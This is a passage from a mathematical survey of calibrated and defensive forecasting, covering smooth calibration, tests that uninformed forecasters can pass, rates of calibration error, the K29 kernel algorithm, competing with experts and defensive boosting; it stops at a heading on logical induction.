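Hart's argument extends to a finite number R of rules. The payoff is now the sum of the R calibration errors, each divided by the full number of days T. In the easier game, where Forecaster knows today's probability of rain, the outcome's deviation from that probability still averages zero on the days a rule picks, because the rule can't depend on the outcome. Each rule therefore adds at most 1/N to the expected total, and the minimax theorem gives a single strategy with a total of at most R/N. A finer grid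 and a longer game make this total as small as one likes. Forecaster can handle countably many rules by bringing them in one at a time, much as Lieb and colleagues did with place selections. This simple version guarantees little for a rule that picks only a vanishing share of the days, but the 2003 theorem covers those rules too.

Ville's objection to collectives also applies here. If Forecaster always announces 0.5, the checking rules become place selections. On the sequence Ville constructs for those selections, Forecaster passes every check, yet a gambler betting at his prices becomes infinitely rich. Calibration, even under many checking rules, is therefore a weaker requirement than preventing every bettor in a broad enough class from becoming infinitely rich.

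### Smooth calibration

Bins with sharp edges can also make a forecaster look worse than he is. Foster and Hart (2018), in *Smooth Calibration, Leaky Forecasts, Finite Recall, and Nash Dynamics*, imagine 200 days with a forecast of 30.01 per cent, 10 of them rainy, and 100 days with a forecast of 29.99 per cent, 80 of them rainy. Counting the two forecasts separately gives a calibration error of about 0.33, even though every forecast was close to 30 per cent and it rained on 30 per cent of the days (90 of 300).

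Smooth calibration pools neighbouring forecasts by letting each one count partly in several bins. With bins centred on multiples of 0.1, a forecast of 0.44 might count with weight 0.6 in the bin at 0.4 and weight 0.4 in the bin at 0.5. The weights change gradually as the forecast changes. Sham Kakade and Foster introduced checks of this kind in 2004, calling them weak calibration, and showed that a deterministic forecaster can pass them.

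The earlier example shows why Forecaster no longer needs to randomize. With gaps of +2 at 0.4 and -3 at 0.5, he had to announce 0.4 with probability 0.6 and 0.5 with probability 0.4. Now he can announce 0.44. The bins at 0.4 and 0.5 share the day's error in the proportions 0.6 and 0.4, as they did on average under the random draw.

To state this generally, let w_i(c) be the weight of forecast c in bin i, with the weights of each forecast adding up to 1, and let G_i be the weighted gap in that bin. Define

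φ(c) = w_1(c)G_1 + w_2(c)G_2 + ...

When Forecaster announces c and the outcome is y, the sum of the squared gaps rises by at most 2(y - c)φ(c) + 1. He can always find a price that keeps the first term at zero or below for both outcomes:

- If φ(0) is zero or negative, he announces 0.
- If φ(1) is zero or positive, he announces 1.
- Otherwise φ is positive at 0 and negative at 1. Since it is continuous, it equals zero at some price in between, and he announces that price.

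After T days, the sum of the squared gaps is at most T. With I bins, the absolute values of the gaps therefore add up to at most √(IT). For 11 bins and 10,000 days, the average error per day is at most 0.033, and this bound holds with certainty.

With more than two possible outcomes, a forecast is a list of probabilities, and the last step requires Brouwer's fixed-point theorem. In their 2021 paper, Foster and Hart also construct a single deterministic procedure that works for every continuous system of bins at once. Their 2018 procedure is practical in other ways, since it uses data from only a fixed number of recent days and keeps its forecasts on a finite grid.

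The chosen price is safe for both outcomes, so Reality may hear it before acting, and Oakes and Dawid's adversary is harmless. Foster and Hart propose announcing 50.01 per cent on odd days and 49.99 per cent on even days. The adversary then makes odd days dry and even days wet, so it rains half the time, which matches the average forecast. The coin-bias Bayesian above is also smoothly calibrated against this adversary, since his forecasts approach 1/2 while the weather alternates. Defensive forecasting handles the adversary in a similar way, and the calibration theorems for logical inductors also use continuous weights.

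Whether smooth calibration is good enough depends on how people use the forecasts. If the forecast is 51 per cent on every dry day and 49 per cent on every wet one, somebody who takes an umbrella whenever it is at least 50 per cent will be wrong every day. Foster and Hart argue in their 2021 paper that people whose decisions are close to a borderline often have reason to choose at random there. If the chance of taking the umbrella rises gradually as the forecast goes from 49 to 51 per cent, the person is right on about half of these days. Smooth calibration is enough for such a user, who needs to know the forecast only approximately.

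### Passing the test in ignorance

Foster and Vohra's forecaster passes the calibration test without knowing anything about the weather, though the test was meant to show whether forecasters have such knowledge. Sandroni proved in 2003 that many other tests have the same flaw. As *The Complexity of Forecast Testing* (Fortnow and Vohra, 2009) states his result, a forecaster with no knowledge of the future can pass, with high probability, any test that passes a forecaster who knows the true distribution.

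Foster and Hart's *Calibeating* (2022) lists Sandroni's theorem among the generalizations of Hart's proof. The theorem applies to any test that gives its verdict after a fixed number of days and passes a truthful expert with probability 0.95, whatever the truth is. If Forecaster knew Reality's strategy, it could pass with probability 0.95 by announcing the true probabilities. By the minimax argument, Forecaster therefore has a random strategy that passes with about that probability against every strategy of Reality's, without knowing which one Reality is using.

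A good calibration record is therefore poor evidence of expertise. Foster and Hart say that nobody should be surprised to find well-calibrated forecasters of elections and sports. Calibrated forecasts can still be useful. A traveller who knows that a city's rain forecasts are calibrated can decide at what percentage to carry an umbrella without studying the city's weather. One stricter measure is the Brier score, the average squared difference between forecasts and outcomes. *Calibeating* describes forecasts that are guaranteed to improve on any given forecaster's Brier score by his calibration error. Someone who knows nothing about the subject can thus correct an expert's miscalibration, but needs the expert's forecasts to do it.

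Dekel and Feinberg (2006), in *Non-Bayesian Testing of a Stochastic Prediction*, avoid Sandroni's theorem by using a different kind of test. The predictor must state a complete probability distribution for the infinite future before seeing any outcomes. In the test, each distribution has a set of sequences on which the predictor passes. The true distribution assigns its own set probability one, so an expert who knows it is sure to pass, but most other distributions assign that set probability zero.

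"Most" has a topological meaning here, which differs from its meaning in probability. For a fair coin, the sequences whose frequency of 1s approaches 1/2 have probability one, but they are topologically exceptional. A topologically typical sequence contains such long runs of 1s and of 0s that its running frequency swings forever between values near 0 and values near 1. Sets that are small in this topological sense are said to be of category I.

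Dekel and Feinberg prove that some test of this type also guarantees that an uninformed predictor fails on uncountably many sequences, however he randomizes. But an uncountable set can still be a very small part of all sequences, and the actual sequence might not be in it. The test also needs an infinite record and a forecast stated in advance for every possible history, which few real forecasters could provide.

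Fortnow and Vohra keep the test finite and limit the forecaster's computing power instead. They describe a test that runs in time proportional to the length of the record, together with a distribution for Reality, such that any ignorant forecaster who can fool the test can also solve computationally difficult problems. In their 2006 version, these problems are PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve with a moderate (polynomial) amount of memory. The test is based on an interactive proof, in which a checker with little computing power questions a prover with much more, and the ignorant forecaster has to play the prover. Sandroni's strategy still exists, but it probably requires too much computation for anyone to carry out.

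A tester who can rule out some distributions in advance may be able to tell informed forecasters from uninformed ones. *Testable Forecasts* (Pomatto, 2021) gives necessary and sufficient conditions on the set of admissible distributions for this to be possible. The best tests divide the probability that the forecaster gave the actual outcomes by the probability that a hypothetical Bayesian observer would have given them. This likelihood ratio is also the capital of a gambler who starts with 1 and bets according to the forecaster's opinions at the observer's prices.

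### How quickly the error can shrink

Work on rates of convergence uses the total error, the sum of the absolute values of the gaps (8 in the first table). Hart's bound of 1/N after N³ days corresponds to a total error of order T^(2/3) after T days, a rate Foster and Vohra had already reached. Fair coin tosses force a total error of at least order √T. For two decades nobody could improve either bound.

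Qiao and Valiant (2020), in *Stronger Calibration Lower Bounds via Sidestepping*, made the first progress with a game played on a row of cells. Each cell stands for a range of forecasts, and a plus or minus sign in it stands for a leftover gap. One player, Reality, points to an empty cell, and the other, Forecaster, puts a sign there. This removes any minus signs further left and any plus signs further right, because Forecaster can now use those forecasts again and make errors in the opposite direction. Reality wants many signs to survive. Qiao and Valiant used a good strategy for Reality to derive a lower bound of order T^0.528 for the calibration error.

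Dagan and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking the T^(2/3) Barrier for Sequential Calibration*, let the pointing player return to cells that have become empty. They proved that if the other player can keep the number of surviving signs to order n^(1-ε) on n cells in n rounds, then some forecaster's total error is at most of order T^(2/3-ε/18). They also found such a strategy, but did not give a specific value for ε, and they raised the lower bound to T^0.54389.

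*Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond T^(2/3)* (Dai and Fishelson, 2026) proves the best explicit upper bound, T^0.662942288. Over a million days, ignoring constant factors, the old bound of T^(2/3) allows 10,000 days of error, the new one about 9,500, and the lower bound is about 1,830, so the true rate is still very uncertain. The proof uses the minimax theorem and gives no efficient procedure. *Efficient Sequential Calibration with O(T^(2/3-ε)) Error Bound* (Zhang, 2026) gives an efficient procedure whose error bound is also below T^(2/3), by an unspecified amount. It takes on the order of T^3.5 × log T steps in total.

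The best achievable rate for smooth calibration is now known to be √T. The total smooth error is the sum of each day's error, y - p, weighted by a function of the forecast p. The function must lie between -1 and 1 and have a slope of at most 1, and the measure uses whichever such function makes the sum largest. Mingda Qiao and Letian Zheng found a forecaster that keeps this total below a constant times √T, and Ji and Gu's *A Matching Lower Bound for Online Smooth Calibration* (2026) shows that no forecaster can guarantee a better rate. A deterministic procedure by Arunachaleswaran and colleagues guarantees a calibration distance of at most 2√T + 1 on every sequence. This distance is the total amount by which one would have to change the forecasts to make them perfectly calibrated.

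Fair coin tosses don't show that √T is the best possible rate here. If it has rained too often, Forecaster can announce 0.51 instead of 0.50 for a while and work off the surplus with almost no calibration error. Ji and Gu's adversary makes such corrections add much more to the error. Let S be the number of rainy days so far minus the sum of the forecasts. As long as S is smaller than √T/3 in size, Reality makes it rain with probability 1/2 + 3S/(4√T). In a game of 10,000 days, a surplus of 20 makes the chance of rain 65 per cent, so Forecaster has to announce more than 0.65 to reduce the surplus on average. After a deficit of 20, he has to announce less than 0.35. His high forecasts are therefore too high and his low ones too low, and the weighting function 1/2 - p makes both errors contribute positively to the sum. If S reaches √T/3 in size, Reality repeats the same outcome until the end,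 so that S can never shrink again. Either way, the expected smooth error is at least 9√T/155.

### Many possible outcomes

Computing time rises steeply with d, the number of possible outcomes each day, because a forecast is a list of d probabilities and the number of bins grows exponentially with d. Hazan and Kakade (2012), in *(weak) Calibration is Computationally Hard*, studied deterministic forecasters and weak calibration, in which each forecast counts partly in the bins around it. They measured the average error per day, adding up the absolute differences over all outcomes. Suppose an algorithm could reduce this error to a fixed power of ε, for bins of width ε, in total computing time polynomial in d and 1/ε. Then there would be fast randomized algorithms for finding Nash equilibria in two-player games and for every other problem in the class PPAD. Most computer scientists think no such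 algorithms exist.

In the proof, the forecaster predicts the moves of two players, each of whom plays a good reply to the forecast of the other's move. Hazan and Kakade smooth these replies so that they change gradually with the forecast. If the forecasts are weakly calibrated, the average move over rounds with similar forecasts must be close to those forecasts. A typical forecast is then nearly a fixed point of the players' replies, which gives an approximate Nash equilibrium, in which neither player can gain much by changing strategy alone. A deterministic forecaster who is calibrated when others can see his forecasts must therefore be able to solve hard fixed-point problems.

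Peng (2025), in *High dimensional online calibration in polynomial time*, returned to classic calibration, with separate bins and a randomizing forecaster. Earlier methods needed about (1/ε)^d days to bring the average error down to ε. Peng's method needs d^(1/ε²), up to logarithmic factors in the exponent, which is polynomial in d for any fixed ε. Each day's forecast takes about d × log(1/ε) steps.

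The algorithm keeps about log(d)/ε² simple forecasters. Each one's forecast is how often each outcome occurred in a recent window, and the window lengths differ widely. Each day the algorithm picks one forecaster at random. A forecaster does badly only if the outcome frequencies keep changing between parts of its window. In that case the outcomes within each part are, on average, less varied, as measured by entropy, than those in the whole window. Entropy starts at no more than log d and can't fall below zero, so this can happen at only a limited number of window lengths, and most of the forecasters must do well.

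Peng's result is consistent with Hazan and Kakade's theorem, which concerns deterministic forecasters and an error that shrinks as d grows, because Peng's forecaster randomizes and aims at a fixed error. Even with a fixed error, the number of days can be very large, since an error of 0.1 makes 1/ε² equal to 100. Peng also proves that every method needs at least about d^(log(1/ε)) days, again up to smaller factors in the exponent. So if the permitted error shrinks like 1/d, the number of days grows faster than any polynomial in d, however much computing power the forecaster has.

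## Defensive forecasting

Foster and Vohra's forecaster passes one kind of test, calibration. In 2005 Vovk and colleagues described a method they named defensive forecasting, which passes any test that takes the form of a continuous betting strategy. Forecaster learns how Skeptic would bet at each possible price, then announces a price at which the bet can't make money.

### A price at which Skeptic can't gain

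In the testing game from the first section, Skeptic bets after hearing the price. Now he has to commit himself beforehand:

- Skeptic announces a continuous function S_n, which gives the number of tickets he will buy at each price p from 0 to 1.
- Forecaster announces a price p_n.
- Reality announces the outcome y_n, and Skeptic's capital becomes K_n = K_(n-1) + S_n(p_n)(y_n - p_n).

Skeptic may choose a new function on every round without revealing later ones in advance. He may also go into debt, since Forecaster's defence works without the usual lower limit on Skeptic's capital.

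The theorem is that Forecaster can keep Skeptic's capital from ever rising, whatever Skeptic and Reality do. He follows this rule:

- If S_n(p) is zero at some price, he announces that price. Skeptic then makes no bet.
- If S_n(p) is positive at every price, he announces 1. Skeptic pays $1 each for tickets that can never be worth more than $1.
- If S_n(p) is negative at every price, he announces 0. Skeptic gives away tickets for nothing and may have to pay out on them.

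By the intermediate value theorem, a continuous function that is never zero has the same sign everywhere, so these cases are the only ones. This completes the proof, which Vovk and colleagues call very simple. The proof assumes nothing about Reality, who hears the price before choosing the outcome and may be trying to help Skeptic.

### Turning laws of probability into forecasts

The theorem is useful because Shafer and Vovk had already written many laws of probability as strategies for Skeptic. For example, their strong law of large numbers gives Skeptic a strategy that makes him infinitely rich unless the average difference between outcomes and forecasts approaches zero. If Forecaster plays defensively against that strategy, Skeptic's capital never rises above 1, so the average difference must approach zero. The law then holds for any sequence of outcomes because of how Forecaster chooses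 his forecasts, whereas in ordinary probability theory it holds because the outcomes follow the stated probabilities.

The same argument turns any law with a continuous strategy into a forecasting algorithm. Vovk and colleagues conjecture that every natural result of classical probability theory has such a strategy. According to Vovk, the strategies in the 2001 book for the laws of large numbers, the law of the iterated logarithm and the central limit theorem are all continuous or easy to make continuous. *Defensive forecasting for linear protocols* gives a general reason to expect continuity. All the specific strategies in the book have computable versions, and a principle that goes back to Brouwer implies that computable functions of a real number are continuous. The conjecture is hard to prove or refute because "natural" has no precise meaning.

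### Unbiased forecasts that are useless

Defensive forecasts are only as good as the law used to make them. For example, one Skeptic from the strong law suspects that the forecasts are too low and always buys ε tickets per dollar. His stake is positive at every price, so Forecaster announces 1 every day. These forecasts are certainly not too low on average, but they are worthless.

Adding a second account that sells tickets helps very little. The combined stake still doesn't depend on today's price, so Forecaster announces 1 when the stake is positive and 0 when it is negative. For very small ε, this means he announces 1 if there have been more rainy days than his forecasts implied, and 0 if there have been fewer.

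In their survey *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting*, Perdomo and Recht (2025) work out what such a forecaster does. Let D be the number of rainy days so far minus the sum of the forecasts, and suppose he announces 0 whenever D is 0. On day 1 he announces 0, so D becomes y_1. He therefore announces 1 on day 2 if it rained on day 1 and 0 if it didn't, so p_2 = y_1. After day 2, D is y_1 + y_2 - y_1 = y_2. The pattern continues, so from day 2 on he always forecasts a repeat of the previous day's weather.

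After T days D equals y_T, so the average forecast differs from the frequency of rain by at most 1/T. No forecaster can guarantee a difference of less than 1/(2T), because the last outcome comes after the last forecast. Yet, as Vovk and colleagues put it, "Forecaster fulfils his task too well." If the weather is a series of fair coin tosses, this nearly optimal forecaster is wrong, with complete confidence, about half the time.

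Perdomo and Recht give an even odder example. Suppose a forecaster must announce an upper limit for each day's rainfall, and the rain has to stay within the limit on 90 per cent of days. He can meet this target almost exactly, without any rainfall data, by announcing the greatest conceivable rainfall on nine days out of ten and an impossibly low figure on the tenth.

### The K29 algorithm

Forecasts become more informative only if Skeptic's stake depends on the price. To check the forecasts near 0.3, he picks a bell-shaped function I(p) that equals 1 at p = 0.3 and falls gradually towards zero on either side, and buys εI(p) tickets per dollar of capital. He gets rich if it rains much more often than forecast on days with a forecast near 0.3. A second account that sells at the same rate makes him rich if it rains much less often than forecast on those days. If Skeptic has such pairs of accounts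 for bells all along the interval from 0 to 1, a Forecaster who keeps the total capital from rising is smoothly calibrated, to within about ε.

Vovk and colleagues simplify this strategy by letting ε shrink towards zero. Let G_j be the weighted gap at bell j, which is the sum of I_j(p_i)(y_i - p_i) over all past rounds i. When ε is tiny, the buying account for this bell holds about 1 + εG_j and the selling account about 1 - εG_j. At price p one buys εI_j(p)(1 + εG_j) tickets and the other sells εI_j(p)(1 - εG_j), a net purchase of 2ε²I_j(p)G_j. The factor 2ε² has no effect on where the total stake is zero, so Forecaster can ignore it. Adding up all the bells gives

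S_n(p) = K(p, p_1)(y_1 - p_1) + ... + K(p, p_(n-1))(y_(n-1) - p_(n-1)),

where K(p, p_i) is the sum of I_j(p)I_j(p_i) over the bells. For closely spaced Gaussian bells of width σ, it is approximately proportional to

K(p, p_i) = exp(-(p - p_i)²/(4σ²)).

K, called a kernel in machine learning, measures how similar two forecasts are. S_n(p) therefore adds up past errors, giving the most weight to those made at prices near p. The smoothly calibrated forecaster in the last section used a function of the same form, φ, with overlapping bins instead of bell-shaped curves. The K29 algorithm announces a price at which S_n is zero. If there is no such price, it announces 1 or 0.

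Here are three rounds with σ = 0.1.

| Round | Stake S_n(p) | Price | Outcome | Error y_n - p_n |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 at every price | 0.5 | 1 | +0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5K(p, 0.5) | 1 | 0 | -1 |
| 3 | 0.5K(p, 0.5) - K(p, 1) | 0.722 | | |

On round 1 there are no past errors, so any price will do and Forecaster picks 0.5. On round 2 the stake is positive everywhere, so he announces 1. On round 3 the stake is zero when K(p, 1) is half of K(p, 0.5). Taking logarithms gives

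(p - 0.5)² - (p - 1)² = -4σ² ln 2.

The left side simplifies to p - 0.75, so the price is 0.75 - 4σ² ln 2, or about 0.722. If the two past errors had been equal in size, they would have cancelled at 0.75, halfway between 0.5 and 1. The error at 1 was twice as large as the one at 0.5, so the price is a little further from 1.

### A trial on artificial data

Vovk and colleagues ran K29 with σ = 0.01 on 1,000 random bits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. They found each forecast by bisection. The program starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and repeatedly halves it, keeping the upper half if S_n is positive at the midpoint and the lower half otherwise. After ten steps the interval is less than 0.001 wide, and its midpoint becomes the forecast.

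They compared K29 with Laplace's rule, which the Bayesian in the last section used to estimate the bias of a coin. On the random bits, the two sets of forecasts were almost indistinguishable. They then added 1,000 zeros followed by 1,000 ones. Laplace's rule gives every past outcome the same weight, so its forecast fell to only about 0.25 by the end of the zeros and rose back to about 0.5 by the end of the ones. K29 moved towards 0 fairly quickly once the zeros began. When the ones began, it moved towards 1 but slowed near 0.5, as if the bits might become random again.

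K29 can react faster because errors made at very different prices hardly affect its current stake. A run of zeros pushes the forecast down to prices where there is little history to outweigh the new errors. But this was a single artificial sequence with one choice of σ, and a method with equal weights was bound to follow the sequence's sudden changes slowly. The example illustrates how K29 behaves but doesn't establish that K29 forecasts better in general.

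### What K29 guarantees

The derivation above takes limits informally, so it doesn't prove anything about the algorithm's errors. The work on linear protocols supplies a direct proof. For forecasts of rain, write e_i for the error y_i - p_i, and let Q_n be the sum of K(p_i, p_j)e_i e_j over all pairs of rounds i and j up to n, including each round paired with itself. When round n ends, this sum changes by

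2S_n(p_n)(y_n - p_n) + K(p_n, p_n)e_n².

Forecaster's choice of price makes the first term zero or negative, and the other term is at most 1, so Q_n is at most n. K29 is named after Andrei Kolmogorov, who used this kind of argument to prove a law of large numbers in 1929.

It follows that for every function F in a large class fixed by the kernel,

|F(p_1)(y_1 - p_1) + ... + F(p_n)(y_n - p_n)| ≤ C√n,

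where C is larger for functions that change more sharply. If F is a narrow bump around 0.3, the sum is the gap between actual and expected rainy days at forecasts near 0.3. Calibration there is therefore good once the number of such forecasts is much larger than √n. Over 10,000 days, 2,000 forecasts near 0.3 may be enough to guarantee a small average error, but 50 are not.

The kernel can also compare side information, such as the season or yesterday's weather. Skeptic's stake then depends mainly on past days with both similar forecasts and similar circumstances. Vovk calls the resulting property calibration-cum-resolution. The forecaster in the last section who missed the pattern of rainy odd-numbered days lacks this property if the side information includes the day's number.

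### Why the adversary does no harm

Oakes and Dawid's adversary makes it rain exactly when the forecast is below 0.5. Vovk and colleagues consider the case where Skeptic's bell-shaped tests include arbitrarily narrow ones around every price. Against this adversary, the defensive forecasts then tend to 0.5. They may stay slightly on the wrong side of 0.5 each day, but no continuous test can separate prices just below 0.5 from prices just above it, and neither can an observer who reads the forecasts to a fixed number of decimals.

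If the kernel's class includes the function F(p) = 1/2 - p, the bound above also gives a rate at which the forecasts approach 1/2 on average. When the forecast is below 1/2, it rains, so y - p is more than 1/2 and F(p) is positive. Otherwise it stays dry, so y - p is at most -1/2 and F(p) is zero or negative. So every day adds at least |p - 1/2|/2 to the sum. Since the sum can't exceed C√n, the average distance of the forecasts from 1/2 is at most 2C/√n.

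As with smooth calibration, someone who acts differently at 49.9 and 50.1 per cent can still be wrong every day.

### More than two outcomes

If the weather can be dry, rainy or snowy, a forecast consists of three probabilities. In the most general version of the game, Skeptic announces a function F(y, P), his gain if Forecaster announces the distribution P and the outcome is y. The average of F(y, P) must be at most zero when y follows P, so that the bet never favours Skeptic according to Forecaster's own probabilities. In the game with one ticket, F(y, p) is S(p)(y - p), whose average is exactly zero.

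Akimichi Takemura proved in 2004 that Forecaster can still prevent Skeptic's capital from rising. His lemma covers any compact space of outcomes and doesn't require Skeptic's gain to be fully continuous in the forecast. The gain at one forecast may be suddenly lower than at the forecasts around it, but not suddenly higher.

Vovk proves the lemma with a minimax theorem of Ky Fan. Let φ(Q, P) be Skeptic's average gain if Forecaster announces P but the outcome follows another distribution Q. By Fan's theorem, there is a forecast P* for which φ(Q, P*) never exceeds the least upper bound of φ(P, P) over all P, whatever Q is. That bound is at most zero, because a bet can't be favourable when the outcome follows the announced distribution. If Q makes a single outcome y certain, φ(Q, P*) equals F(y, P*). Skeptic therefore can't gain at P*, whatever the outcome.

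Levin's neutral measure rests on the same argument, applied once to whole infinite sequences. Vovk prefers to apply it one round at a time, since a measure on whole sequences may take a lot of computation and would also have to assign probabilities to the side information.

Vovk, Nouretdinov and colleagues prove the result geometrically for what they call linear protocols. Forecasts and outcomes are points in a space, Skeptic's stake is an arrow s, and his gain is the inner product of s with y - f, where y is the outcome and f the forecast. With three kinds of weather, the outcomes are the corners of a triangle and the forecasts are the points inside it or on its edges. Other cases fit too:

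- The outcome can be an amount, such as millimetres of rain up to some maximum, and the forecast an expected amount.
- Forecaster can announce an expected amount m and also an expected squared error v. Skeptic can then buy tickets that pay y - m and others that pay (y - m)² - v. If m is 10, v is 4 and 13 millimetres fall, a ticket of the second kind pays 9 - 4, or 5.

Forecaster has no reason to forecast outside the region the outcomes span. If he announced a price of 1.2 for an outcome that can only be 0 or 1, Skeptic could sell tickets at that price and make as much money as he liked.

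A forecast f is safe if moving from f along Skeptic's arrow S(f), and then to the nearest permitted forecast, leads back to f. This two-step move is continuous in f, so such an f exists by Brouwer's theorem. The proof uses an extension of the theorem that also covers infinitely many dimensions. At this f, either S(f) is zero and Skeptic doesn't bet, or f lies on the boundary of the permitted region and the arrow points straight out. In the second case, no outcome lies farther than f in the direction of the arrow, so Skeptic can't gain. For example, if Skeptic always buys one ticket on snow and nothing else, Forecaster announces that snow is certain.

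This proves that a safe forecast exists without showing how to find it. With two outcomes, Forecaster can search for one by repeatedly halving an interval. With three outcomes the possible forecasts form a triangle, and with more they form a higher-dimensional shape, where there is no equally simple search. Vovk and colleagues left efficient computation as an open problem.

### Randomizing against abrupt bettors

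Foster and Vohra's forecaster can withstand bettors whose stakes change abruptly with the price, but only by randomizing its forecasts. In *Continuous and randomized defensive forecasting*, Vovk (2007) derives this result from the continuous theory by having Forecaster smooth Skeptic's stakes.

The bettor from the first section buys one ticket at prices below 0.5 and sells one at 0.5 or above. Against this bettor, Forecaster can look at the stakes at just two prices, 0.49 and 0.51, and draw a straight line between them. The smeared stake is +1 at 0.49 and -1 at 0.51, so it is zero at 0.50. Because 0.50 is an equal mixture of the two prices, Forecaster tosses a fair coin to decide which one to announce.

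If it rains, the bettor gains 0.51 when the price is 0.49 and loses 0.49 when the price is 0.51, for an average gain of 0.01. If it stays dry, he loses 0.49 at the lower price and gains 0.51 at the higher one, for the same average. Forecaster can make this gain as small as he likes by moving the two prices closer together. If he limits it to ε/2 on the first round, ε/4 on the second and so on, the expected total stays below ε.

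Vovk's general proof covers the space of forecasts with small overlapping regions and picks one forecast from each. The smeared bet at any point is a weighted average of Skeptic's bets at the forecasts picked from nearby regions, with weights that vary continuously from point to point. The continuous theorem gives a point where the smeared bet can earn at most a tiny amount. Forecaster then draws one of the picked forecasts at random, using the weights at that point as probabilities. If there are finitely many outcomes, he needs no more forecasts to draw from than there are outcomes, and those forecasts can be made arbitrarily close together.

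Reality has to act before the draw, as in Foster and Vohra's game. Vovk makes the draw part of the game by adding a fourth player, Random Number Generator, and letting Forecaster bet against its choices. Forecaster also starts with a capital of 1 and can't go into debt. He can keep Skeptic's capital from ever exceeding 1 + ε times his own. If Skeptic turns 1 into 1,000, Forecaster's bets have turned 1 into almost 1,000, so the random numbers are at fault.

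Vovk traces the continuous method to Levin and says that Kakade and Foster rediscovered it, followed by Takemura, Vovk and Shafer. He credits the randomized method to Foster and Vohra, who worked independently of Levin's idea.

### Competing with experts

Perdomo and Recht use defensive forecasting to derive several standard results in machine learning. One concerns a forecaster who hears the forecasts of N experts each morning and wants to do almost as well as the best of them. He doesn't know in advance which expert that will be.

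Let L be Forecaster's total squared error so far and L_j that of expert j. Give each expert an account containing exp(2(L - L_j)), which is large if the expert has done much better than Forecaster. All the accounts start at 1, so their total starts at N. If Forecaster announces p, expert j says f_j and the outcome is y, account j grows by the factor

exp(2((p - y)² - (f_j - y)²)).

Perdomo and Recht prove that p times this factor after rain, plus (1 - p) times the factor after a dry day, never exceeds 1. For example, suppose Forecaster says 0.5 and the expert says 0.9. The factor is about 1.62 if it rains and 0.33 if it doesn't, and the average is 0.97. Each account's bets are therefore fair or worse at Forecaster's price, and so are the combined bets of all the accounts.

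Forecaster can therefore treat the total as the capital of a Skeptic and find a price at which it doesn't rise after either outcome. He looks for a price at which the total would be the same whether or not it rained. If the total would always be higher after rain he announces 1, and if it would always be lower he announces 0. The total then stays at or below N forever. No single account can exceed N either, so 2(L - L_j) is at most ln N for every expert, and

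L ≤ L_j + (ln N)/2.

With 1,000 experts, Forecaster's total squared error exceeds the best expert's by at most about 3.5, however many forecasts he makes. Someone who always announced 0.5 would accumulate a total squared error of 3.5 in 14 forecasts. Vovk proved in 2007 that a defensive forecaster could compete with experts in this way, and Perdomo and Recht add the explicit algorithm.

Defensive forecasts are also useful for decisions because, for a broad range of tests, the average result on the actual outcomes is close to what it would have been if coins with the announced biases had produced them. This property, called outcome indistinguishability, lets a person choose each action as if the forecast were the true probability. Suppose that the loss from any action differs by at most B between rain and dry weather. Over T days, the person's total loss exceeds that of the best fixed action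 by at most 2B√(2T), which for B = 1 and 10,000 days is about 283, or 0.028 a day. This version of the result requires the difference between the losses in the two kinds of weather to vary continuously with the forecast, so it doesn't cover someone who starts taking an umbrella when the forecast reaches exactly 50 per cent.

Perdomo and Recht stress that all such guarantees are relative. If every expert is poor, a forecaster who matches the best one is poor too. The forecaster's method corrects past errors but can't ensure that the future will resemble the past.

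### Efficient forecasts of many quantities

*Defensive Generation* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) shows how to compute defensive forecasts when there are many outcomes or many quantities to predict. Forecaster is allowed to choose at random, so he needs only a distribution over points for which Skeptic's average gain is at most zero whatever happens, rather than a single point at which Skeptic can't gain. Finding this distribution is an expected variational inequality problem, which recent algorithms can solve efficiently. With d outcomes or dimensions, the work on day t is polynomial in d and grows logarithmically with t. Hazan and Kakade's hardness result doesn't rule this out because it concerns deterministic forecasters.

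The total error on each test grows like √T, the best possible rate. The tests come from classes defined by a kernel, as in K29, and don't use separate bins, so the much slower rates for classic calibration in many dimensions don't apply.

One example is a daily forecast of rainfall in all 50 American states. The algorithm produces a joint distribution concentrated on 51 possible patterns of rain. Its averages match the rainfall in each state, and its correlations match how often it rains in neighbouring states on the same day, when tested with any linear function of the day's weather data. These tests cover only means and products of pairs, so a forecast could pass them all and still misjudge the chance of a storm that hits ten states at once.

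### Defensive boosting

Boosting builds an accurate predictor from weak ones, each of which may do only slightly better than guessing. When data arrive one item at a time, existing methods usually run many weak learners and combine their answers. The method in *Defensive Boosting for Online Probabilistic Forecasting* (Noarov and Roth, 2026) needs only one weak learner, because it uses that learner to bet against the forecasts.

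The algorithm rescales probabilities to run from -1 to 1, so that a forecast μ corresponds to the probability (1 + μ)/2. Each day the weak learner outputs a stake h, which is positive if it predicts that the forecast will be too low. Another bettor stakes θμ, where θ becomes negative if past forecasts have tended to be overconfident. The algorithm averages the two stakes, giving more weight to whichever bettor has been gaining, and chooses the μ that makes the combined stake zero. With equal weights, h = 0.4 and θ = -0.8, the combined stake is 0.2 - 0.4μ, which is zero at μ = 0.5, a probability of 0.75. The combined stake is always linear in μ, so finding the forecast takes a single division.

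Because neither bettor can gain much, the errors have little correlation with the forecasts themselves or with any weak predictor. Noarov and Roth derive two guarantees from this:

- On every sequence, the Brier score is at most that of the best weighted combination of weak predictors, plus a term of order 1/√T. The combination's weights must stay within a fixed limit.
- Suppose that however one reweights the days, without concentrating on too few of them, some weak predictor has a correlation of at least γ with the outcomes. The average error |y - p| then falls to ε after about 1/(γ²ε) days, up to logarithmic factors.

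The proof of the second guarantee gives each day the weight |y - p|. If rain counts as +1 and dry weather as -1, the weight times the outcome is y - p. A weak predictor's weighted correlation with the outcomes therefore depends on its correlation with the forecast errors, which the algorithm has made small. If the average error stayed high, the weights would be spread over many days on which no weak predictor did noticeably better than guessing, which would contradict the assumption. When the assumption is false and the error stays high, the weights show which days are hard for the whole class of weak predictors.

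Noarov and Roth tested the algorithm on artificial data and four real datasets against four methods that each maintain 100 weak learners, and against a combination of all four. Their algorithm had the lowest Brier score on electricity prices and room occupancy. It roughly tied for the best score on airline delays, and on bank marketing data it came within 0.001 of the 400-learner combination. The 100-learner methods took 20 to 66 times as long per round. Four datasets are too few to show how often the accuracy would hold on other data, but the time saving follows directly from running one learner instead of 100.

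## The logical induction criterion and its algorithm

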